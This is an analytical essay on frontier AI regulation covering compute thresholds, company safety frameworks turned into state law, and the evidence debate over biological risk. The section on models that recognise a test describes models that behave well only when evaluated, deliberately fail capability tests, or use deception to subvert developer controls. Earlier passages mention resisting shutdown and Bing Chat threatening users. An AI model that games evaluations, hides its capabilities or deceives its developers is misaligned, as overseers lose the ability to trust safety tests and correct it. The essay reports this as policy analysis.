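In July 2023, 24 researchers from universities, think tanks, a law firm and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). They called for safety standards, registration and reporting for frontier models, which they defined as models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They admitted that this definition was too vague for a statute and discussed more precise ones in an appendix.

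*Frontier AI Regulation* argued for a definition that developers could apply before training a model, but made no definite recommendation. The simplest option it described was to cover any broadly capable model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". Another was to cover any model that seemed likely to outperform the best one already shown to be safe. That rule would keep itself up to date, but a regulator would have to predict how a planned model would compare with an existing one, which the paper considered far from straightforward.

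A few paragraphs later, Anderljung and colleagues used the same number for a different purpose. They suggested exempting every model below "(say) 1E26 FLOP", so that academics and small companies would know the rules did not apply to them. They gave little reason for that figure. In a footnote, they put the cost of such a training run at close to $100 million or more. They also wrote that no broadly capable model yet seemed to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, which is consistent with a threshold above every model then in use.

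Less than four months later, Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. The matching number is weaker evidence of influence than a shared phrase would be, because anyone who wanted a round power of ten just above GPT-4's training compute would have chosen 10^26 without reading the appendix.

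Researchers had a way to influence the drafting. In a letter to the research organisation RAND (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, which contains the threshold. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made in Senate testimony in September 2023. A RAND spokesperson described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was attacking the order and had reason to exaggerate RAND's role, and his account concerns the section as a whole, not the threshold specifically. The public record doesn't show who chose 10^26 or what other figures they considered.

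It is easier to credit researchers with the choice of compute as the metric than with the specific number. LawAI's legal analysis, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, notes that various scholars and AI companies had backed a compute threshold, so the idea would probably have reached the White House even without any particular paper. Researchers therefore had considerable leverage as a group, though each publication had little.

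### The European line

The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI systems according to their intended use, which suits a tool for screening job applicants better than a model with thousands of uses. According to the law firm CMS, a draft of June 2023 added rules for "foundation models", and in December negotiators discussed further rules for "very capable" ones. Between those dates, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), from the think tank The Future Society, set out how duties could rise with risk across several classes of model.

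The negotiators chose compute to separate the classes, against Google's advice. In a paper written in October, Google (2023) argued that any additional tier should depend on a model's tested performance and not on compute, number of users or training data. It wanted voluntary codes or similar forums to decide which tests would count. Tested performance is closer to what regulators care about, but it can't be measured until the model is finished, and voluntary codes would probably have let developers help decide whom the law covered.

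The figure was unsettled until very late. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, published in December 2023, described the thresholds as "hotly debated", with proposals ranging from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP. Article 51 of the final Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above that line and Anthropic's Claude 2 below it, at 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

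Heim and Koessler attribute the tenfold difference between the two thresholds to different aims. The US order covered models beyond any that then existed, while the EU wanted to include the most advanced ones already in use. The Act's text supports this, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. But they offered this explanation afterward, and it remains unclear whether the negotiators reasoned this way or who first proposed 10^25.

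A badly chosen number does less damage in the EU because 10^25 is only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark converted the two compute thresholds into training costs in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He concluded that very few US companies had spent $100 million on one training run, while many companies, including some in Europe, had spent more than $10 million. He therefore expected the EU to regulate far more companies than it had planned for.

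### Objections and replies

The most common complaint was that the numbers were arbitrary. *Data-Centric AI Governance* called the 10^26 threshold arbitrary. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, wrote in July 2024 that there was no clear scientific support for using compute as a proxy for risk, and that the thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker had written the 2023 proposal with 23 others, although its title page warned that not every author endorsed every claim.

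Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to the thresholds' purpose. A threshold can be crude if crossing it leads only to reports and tests. That is a good defence of compute as a metric, but it doesn't justify choosing 10^26 over, say, 3 × 10^25, and later research hasn't settled where the threshold should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, four of which name an amount of training compute that states should prohibit. One sets it at 10^24 FLOP, another at 10^25 and the other two at 10^27, a thousandfold range.

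Other critics thought the rules punished scale itself. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked on a podcast what would happen if curing cancer required a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Under the executive order, the developer would have had to report the run and its safety tests, but could still have trained the model. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's SB 1047, argued that a high threshold helped developers because it exempted models that testing had already shown incapable of critical harm.

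Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told KSL that the metric had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete. He said developers were doing more with smaller models, and a widely used product could do harm without coming near the threshold. Heim and Koessler agree that products below the threshold can do harm, and say such harms need rules for particular uses of AI, which the EU Act also contains. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047. He conceded that the thresholds did not capture exactly what their supporters wanted but called this "a poor argument" for doing nothing. The Brussels think tank CFG called the EU's method imperfect but the best available, and warned that the requirements attached to it could be out of date before they took effect.

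### How the line aged

Clark's prediction about the EU line was right, at least about the number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated how many models had crossed each line and forecast how many would by the end of 2028.

| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 (Heim and Koessler) | A handful | None officially reported |
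| April 2025 (Kumar and Manning) | About 30 | 2 |
| End of 2028, forecast (Kumar and Manning) | 165 (90% interval 103 to 306) | 81 (90% interval 45 to 148) |

Kumar and Manning start from the total compute the world will use for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume 40 percent of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They then divide this share among models of different sizes in the proportions they observed from 2017 to 2023. Their database leaves out obscure models, which lowers the counts, but they also count models that nobody will offer in Europe or the United States. The total is therefore not a forecast of how many models each law will cover.

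They also tested a moving threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a workload a regulator could plan for. Heim and Koessler argue that the Act's wording about the most advanced models already implies a moving threshold.

Although the growing number of models above the fixed lines suggests that the lines are too low, better training methods suggest that they are too high. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that the same number of FLOP would produce greater capabilities over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would need 10^26 / 3^3, or about 3.7 × 10^24, three years later, which is below even the EU's line. Anderljung and colleagues suggested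 a threshold that would fall by formula, as some sums in US law rise with inflation. Neither the US order nor the EU Act adopted one.

Computation also became cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that cost $100 million in 2023 would cost about $37 million in 2026. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more small companies and misses more of the capable models. Egan and Heim had pointed out in 2023 that a threshold might need to fall as training became more efficient, or rise as society learned to manage the risks. Heim and Koessler gave the growing number of smaller companies covered as another reason to raise it.

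Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, weakens the link between compute and capability more abruptly. The small model acquires much of the large one's ability. If the large model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one 3 × 10^24, the small one on its own is under both lines. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay he has since revised, Aguirre proposed adding the two together, which gives 2.03 × 10^26. A recital of the EU Act, a passage that explains how to read the articles, counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward a model's total. That would seem to cover producing the training examples but not training the large model.

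Training compute is also a poor indicator of how much computation a model uses when it runs. From late 2024, developers released reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering and do better on hard problems when given more computation, so two users can get quite different performance from the same model. After the main training run, developers also train these models with long periods of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

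This made Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main training run look worse. They had given it partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total compute, and at most about 14 percent in the general-purpose models they knew of. They recognised that the main run might come to matter less, but expected any change to be gradual. The EU had already decided to count later training too, and California then did the same in SB 53. Researchers' newer proposals go further. Three of the four international proposals with numerical limits in *How to Catch a GPU* also limit or monitor the speed of computing clusters, which affects running a model as well as training it.

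### Who can change the number

All three instruments anticipated that their number would go out of date, but they gave the job of changing it to different people.

| Instrument | Line | Who can start a change | What a change requires | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Secretary of Commerce | Consulting three other departments and the director of national intelligence | No; revoked January 2025 |
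| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | European Commission | A delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block | No sign of it |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Any legislator; a state department makes yearly recommendations | A new statute | No; first recommendations due by January 2027 |

The US order had the easiest procedure for changing its threshold. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until those conditions were defined, the threshold was 10^26 operations. Commerce had not replaced that default when the next president revoked the order. In the EU, the Commission must amend the threshold when technology requires it, and the change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period, usually three months.

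The Commission has instead used interpretation to change which companies the line affects. In 2025, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, its AI Office proposed guidance for companies that modify someone else's model. A company that used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP to modify a model with systemic risk would take on the duties of that model's provider. The AI Office believed no existing modification was that large. Such guidance can change who has duties without amending Article 51, and neither Parliament nor the Council votes on it.

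California's lawmakers had expert advice on updating thresholds before they wrote SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, the governor commissioned a study from academics. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warned that thresholds could become hard to change and recommended that laws allow for replacing the metric as well as the value. LawAI told the same group that a law should name a capable body to update its scope and give that body the information and expertise to do so. SB 53 follows part of this advice by requiring the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

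One likely reason nobody has moved either threshold is that any change would meet a well-supported objection, since cheaper chips are a reason to raise it and better methods are a reason to lower it. Leaving the number alone needs no justification. The 10^26 figure also spread to other rules. SB 1047 used it, as did the Biden administration's January 2025 framework for AI export controls, which the next administration abandoned that May. By the time SB 53 adopted it, the executive order that had made the number familiar had been revoked. As in Pierson's urn model, an early choice shaped later ones, and an example from an appendix became the standard American figure without anyone publishing a study of whether it was the right one.

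### Why later laws added money

The 2023 proposals used compute thresholds both to identify models that might be dangerous and to spare companies that couldn't afford compliance. A single threshold could serve both purposes while 10^26 FLOP cost around $100 million, but it became worse at protecting small companies as compute prices fell.

SB 1047 added a spending test to the compute threshold, covering only models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost at least $100 million to train. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price for chips. By that estimate, the spending test was already stricter than the compute threshold in 2024, and a developer would have had to use about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before the bill applied. If the computation a dollar buys kept doubling every 2.1 years, the effective threshold would reach about 5 × 10^26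 FLOP four years later. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted the compute threshold to fall over time, but a fixed spending test makes it rise.

Bommasani and colleagues grouped the possible tests by whether they measure the company, the cost of the model, its capabilities or its effect on the public, and advised lawmakers to choose one that matched the purpose of each duty. A company's ability to pay for compliance is easier to judge from its accounts than from the FLOP used to train its models. SB 53 keeps 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for a frontier model, but imposes its heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

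Revenue is easy to check and doesn't change when chips become cheaper, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells almost nothing could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP and escape the heavier duties.

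## Company safety frameworks and model tests as first drafts of law

A compute threshold determines which developers a law covers, but not what they must do. Most of the duties in American frontier AI laws grew out of the safety framework, a kind of company policy that researchers proposed in 2023. Within three years, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

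### From test results to decisions

By 2023 developers routinely tested their models for bias, false statements and toxic language. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed also testing for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the proposal already had supporters inside the companies that would have to carry it out.

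"Model evaluation for extreme risks" distinguishes two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and the paper lists nine abilities to look for, including hacking, deception and help with building weapons. Alignment evaluations measure whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting attempts to shut it down. The paper recommends that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves on its own. Under this rule, a developer can't dismiss a bad result by arguing that its customers are well-meaning.

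Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test models at every stage. Before a large training run, a developer would test smaller models and try to predict what the large one could do. It would test again during training and before release, and keep testing after release because users find new ways to use a model and developers keep updating it. The researchers said a developer that got a worrying result should delay or pause training, change its methods, or train a weaker model. They also called for outside researchers and independent auditors to examine models, and suggested that an auditor or regulator might one day have to approve risky training runs.

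ARC Evals, a non-profit group that tested models for dangerous abilities and later took the name METR, turned this into a policy that a company could adopt. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a document stating which capabilities a developer can handle with its current safeguards, and when it would stop deploying or enlarging its models until the safeguards improved. A good policy has five parts: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. In METR's example about biological weapons, they work roughly like this:

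1. The developer names a capability that its current safeguards couldn't contain, such as guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols.
2. It tests its models for early signs of that capability.
3. It states the safeguards that the capability would require. Users must be unable to get this help from the model, and security must be strong enough to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.
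4. If it can't stop users from getting help, it doesn't deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it can't secure the weights, it builds no more models with this capability until it can.

Accountability covers whether the company does what it promised. METR wanted outsiders to be able to check this, and did not want changes to the policy to be rushed or secret.

### Agreeing without a shared forecast

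METR expected these policies to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose pausing costs 100 units, releasing a dangerous model without safeguards costs 1,000, and a pause would prevent that harm. A worried legislator thinks the next model has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, while a sceptic thinks the chance is 2 percent.

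The worried legislator supports an immediate pause because its expected net benefit, by their estimate, is 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400. The sceptic's estimate is 0.02 × 1,000 − 100 = −80. If the developer instead pauses only when a perfect test finds the danger, each pause has a net benefit of 1,000 − 100 = 900. The expected benefit is then 0.5 × 900 = 450 for the worried legislator and 0.02 × 900 = 18 for the sceptic, so both can support the rule without settling their disagreement.

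Real tests make mistakes. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, d the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and f the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags, then

net benefit = p × d × 900 − (1 − p) × f × 100

If the test catches every dangerous model but also flags one harmless model in five, the sceptic's expected benefit falls from 18 to −1.6, while the worried legislator's is still 440. False alarms therefore lose the support of the people the conditional rule was designed to win over. METR acknowledged that the science of these tests was very new and that it might prove impossible to catch early warning signs reliably without constant false alarms.

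### From a company policy to three state laws

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels used by laboratories that handle dangerous germs. According to the explainer *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?*, level 1 covers systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess, and level 2 covers systems that show early signs of dangerous capabilities. Higher levels required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time.

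Politicians noticed the idea almost immediately. METR's page, published the same month, cited a California state senator's press release and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. Yet METR wrote that the policies were intended as a first step for companies "rather than designed for policymakers", and that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It hoped that companies would work out the practical details, and that regulators could later learn from their experience and hire their staff.

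METR reworded that passage in October 2023 because readers feared the policies would look like a good substitute for regulation. Safety researchers disagreed about this. elifland's *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), a topic page on the forum LessWrong, lists posts titled "RSPs are pauses done right" and "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong".

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

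The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, followed in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security also requires a framework with levels of risk, but it lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

California was the first American state to turn the practice into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" explaining its approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards and the security of its unreleased models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the governor described the law as a blueprint for other states.

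New York had passed a stricter bill in June 2025, before California's became law. That version would have barred developers from deploying models that created an "unreasonable" risk of a disaster, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which she signed in March 2026. The amended text, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one that closely follows California's.

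Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Lawmakers modelled it on the California and New York laws, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). They added a requirement that developers hire an independent auditor every year, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to do so.

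The table compares the five texts. The state entries draw mainly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An asterisk marks what a text took from earlier voluntary policies or pledges.

| | Seoul commitments (2024) | EU Code, safety chapter (2025) | California SB 53 (2025) | New York RAISE Act (amended 2026) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
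| Publishing a framework | Yes* | Full text to the AI Office*; public summary where needed | Yes, with redactions* | Yes, with redactions* | Yes, from 2028* |
| Testing | Against the company's own thresholds* | Required for four named risks* | Against the company's own thresholds*; must publish summaries of results | As in California* | As in California* |
| Outside checks | Company explains whether and how outsiders take part* | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Company describes its use of third parties*; no audit | As in California* | Yearly independent audit, from 2028 |
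| Incident reporting | None | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in New York |
| Penalties | None | None in the Code; under the Act, up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | As in New York |

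The states copied each other's wording. California and New York both define a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". An earlier version of the Illinois bill, *SB0315*, has the same definition word for word. New York's law also repeats, almost verbatim, California's finding that developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice.

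The link from METR to California's SB 53 is in the ideas, since the statute doesn't repeat METR's wording. Four of METR's five parts are easy to find in the law. Limits became the thresholds that a company defines, protections became its mitigations, evaluation became its assessments, and accountability became internal governance and public reporting. The fifth part, response, which METR intended to include pausing, became a duty to describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law doesn't require a company to stop, whatever the assessment results.

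The asterisks also show which research ideas companies had adopted by the time the laws were written. Shevlane and colleagues called for independent audits in 2023, but companies had not made them standard practice. Legislators deleted a clause from SB 53 that would have required audits from 2030, as the drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. Michigan had a bill with yearly audits in 2025, and Illinois enacted one that applies from 2028. Frameworks took two years to go from METR's page to a statute, while audits took three and won't apply until nearly five years after Shevlane and colleagues proposed them.

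### Why legislators copied what companies already did

The best evidence of what made frameworks attractive comes from the bill's supporters. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis senators received before their final vote, quotes a letter from the Secure AI Project, one of three groups that sponsored the bill. The group wrote that the requirement to publish and follow a safety plan matches commitments companies had already made, and called the burden "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Sponsors want a bill to look modest, and parts of the letter describe an earlier version of the bill, but the letter still shows which argument they expected to persuade legislators.

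A senator's staff didn't have to invent a way of managing the risk from biological weapons, because companies' existing frameworks already contained several. A developer would also find it awkward to call a duty unworkable after promising in Seoul to perform it. Anthropic supported the bill, according to California's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025), although several business associations opposed it. DellaVigna and colleagues found a similar advantage for existing practices in the American city trials, where officials kept most improvements to letters they already sent and dropped most new letters.

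The law also let legislators avoid the argument over how likely a catastrophe was. SB 53's findings state only that "there is concern" that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks. The Assembly committee stressed that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed such risks. A legislator who thought the danger remote could vote for the bill, much as the sceptic in the example accepts a conditional pause.

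The law serves a purpose even if companies were already doing nearly everything it required, because it also binds those that care less about keeping voluntary pledges. The California Legislature found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. Carnegie noted in July 2025 that even leading companies published model reports irregularly and that no major developer published risk assessments of models it used only internally. The bill would have required developers to publish those assessments, but the final law requires only that they send summaries to the state in confidence.

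The incident reports and stronger whistleblower protections in SB 53 had little to do with the company frameworks. The sponsors traced them to the governor's expert report by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, which had recommended both. Research therefore reached the legislature by two routes, METR's idea through companies and the expert report directly. The route through companies gave researchers great influence over the law's form but less over its strictness, because the companies had already decided what they were willing to do.

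### Letting companies write their own duties

SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, and separately forbids false or misleading statements about how the developer follows it. However, the company still decides where to set a danger threshold, which safeguards are sufficient, and what result should stop a release, because the law doesn't specify these.

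A developer can also change its framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one. Suppose a framework says the company won't release a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, and a test then shows that its newest model does. Releasing that model would be a violation. But the company could first replace the promise with a weaker one, release the model, and publish the new framework within 30 days of the change. It might face public criticism, but it wouldn't be in violation if it followed the weaker framework. New York and Illinois also allow this.

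The penalty may even encourage vague promises, because the more a company commits to in its framework, the more the attorney general can enforce. This incentive is probably weak, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of the revenue of any developer large enough to be covered. The embarrassment of a public violation may matter more than the fine. Companies also have reasons to promise a lot, such as reassuring customers and recruits.

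For example, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The new version dropped the promise to pause development whenever the company's safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.0 relies instead on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its plans for improving safeguards.

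Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. In its announcement, the company added that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. These are serious arguments. If a careful company stops and less careful rivals continue, the most capable model may end up in worse hands. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would set a company back, and a leading company will nearly always have a rival close behind. The exception for competition could therefore cover most of the situations in which the promise would have mattered.

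*The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), in the newsletter *Transformer*, described the change as the end of an era for such promises. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had helped word the 2023 proposal, told *Time* that he understood the change but saw it as further evidence that society wasn't prepared for catastrophic risks from AI.

METR had foreseen the problem. Its 2023 page suggests that a developer could keep enlarging its models if its rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. METR's condition was that the developer tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. SB 53 requires developers to justify changes to their frameworks, but not to make that kind of admission. Anthropic had published and explained earlier revisions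 of its framework before any law required it, so SB 53 probably changed little about how the public learned of version 3.0.

The EU's approach is harder for a company to evade by rewriting its framework. A company that signs the Code must still meet the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, and the Commission can fine it for failing in that duty even if it has followed its own framework. In practice, this depends on whether the Commission's staff can recognise an inadequate framework and are willing to say so. Researchers who can judge frameworks therefore have a continuing role.

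### Models that recognise a test

Even a company that never weakened its safety framework would still depend on its tests. The 2023 list of dangerous capabilities by Shevlane and colleagues includes situational awareness, which lets a model tell whether it is in training, under evaluation or in ordinary use. If such a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, it would pass and then misbehave after release.

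Models have since become fairly good at noticing when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. A model has to recognise a test before it can deliberately behave differently in one, but recognising a test doesn't prove that it does.

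In 2026 the problem began to affect safety assessments directly. The second International AI Safety Report, published that February, said it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The same month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's tests, reported on early checks by Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour. But because the model remarked so often that it might be in a test, Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

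Models' ability to recognize tests is a bigger problem for alignment evaluations than for dangerous-capability evaluations. A model that suspects it is being tested can behave well during an alignment evaluation, so the result is weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. To hide a capability, it would have to fail on purpose, and developers can make this harder by training it to do its best on similar tasks. Company safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, so the problem affects them less than it first appears to. It still affects them wherever a company argues that a capable model is safe because it behaves well.

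In the earlier example, this would reduce political support for the rule. Suppose the test flags one harmless model in ten and catches every dangerous one. The sceptic then expects a net benefit of 18 − 9.8 = 8.2 from a conditional pause. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and pass it, the net benefit falls to 9 − 9.8 = −0.8, and the sceptic should oppose the rule. The worried legislator still supports it, but gets only half the protection they expected.

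State laws do little about this. SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but not to say whether the model appeared to recognise the tests. It also requires them to report when a model uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Exempting those evaluations is sensible in one respect, because a company that had to report every deception it provoked in a laboratory would have a reason to stop looking, but it also means that the state may never hear of the clearest warnings.

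Illinois's auditors will have more access, including to unredacted versions of what a company publishes. Latham & Watkins expect suitable auditors to be scarce at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence the law requires. Auditors will assess whether a developer has substantially complied with the law. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company ran the tests promised in its framework without having to judge whether the model behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested.

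## Making rules on thin evidence: the debate and the case of biological risk

In September 2023 METR used biological weapons as its example of a danger that should make a developer stop. A month later the US government set a special reporting threshold for AI models trained on biological data. Nobody had yet published a full controlled study of whether chatbots made such weapons easier to build. Researchers who influence a rule early usually do so before such evidence exists, and people who agree that a danger is plausible still disagree about whether to wait for the evidence before making rules.

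### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve within months, but evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to severe harm. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, with the added difficulty that evidence about one generation of models can be out of date by the time researchers publish it.

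More than 30 people write the report under Bengio as chair, and outside specialists check the early drafts. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations then comments on a consolidated draft. The published list of nominators includes China, the EU and the UN but not the United States, where most leading developers are based. Senior academics, civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also comment. The writers decide what to change, and they make no policy recommendations.

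Having so many reviewers makes the report hard to dismiss as one lobby's opinion, but also slow to produce. The 2026 edition came out in February and covers evidence published before December 2025, so it missed two large studies of biological risk that appeared the same month.

This edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems, and drops subjects such as bias and copyright that the first edition covered. Bengio and colleagues found the evidence uneven. There is plenty of data on AI-generated fakes and software vulnerabilities, while claims about future systems rest on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. The evidence on biological weapons falls somewhere between. One OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of specialists on a test of troubleshooting virology procedures, but an attacker also needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill.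 Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI's effect on the actual risk remained substantially uncertain.

### How much proof to demand

Critics of early rules ask how much danger AI adds to what already exists, which they call its marginal risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several statements of this view before arguing against it. The clearest is from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". That year Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, and several colleagues opposed SB 1047, partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties.

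If a chatbot tells people only what they could find in a library, a rule that blocks those answers prevents no attacks. But the rule immediately hinders scientists, who need much of the same information to make vaccines. A regulator who can't estimate how much risk the chatbot adds can't tell whether the rule does more good than harm.

However, a series of models can each pass the test while the total risk grows substantially. Suppose each new model makes a novice 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the previous one did. If a regulator compares every model only with its predecessor, none looks alarming, but after five generations the novice is 1.2^5, or about 2.5, times as likely to succeed. The regulator needs a fixed baseline, such as a novice's chance of success using the internet without AI.

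Observed harm is also a poor guide to rare disasters. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If every flight carried the same chance of disaster, q, the chance of nine safe flights was (1 − q)^9. That falls below 5 percent only when q is above about 28 percent, so nine successes couldn't rule out a failure rate of one in four. Similarly, if AI added a 5 percent chance of a biological attack every year, the chance of three years without an attack would still be 0.95^3, or 86 percent.

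Casper and colleagues mainly argue that the available evidence is biased and that a high standard of proof helps keep it biased. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are much easier to measure than others. A large majority of computer science professors have taken money from big technology companies or worked for them.

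Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with older campaigns against regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer wrote that the science of climate change was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Casper and colleagues print both statements beside one from Lofgren's letter and invite readers to guess which is about AI.

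The comparison with tobacco shows that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but it doesn't show that the demand was one in the case of AI. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already reported that smoking caused lung cancer, so Congress had good evidence to act on. In 2024, by contrast, the published studies of AI and biological weapons had found little effect.

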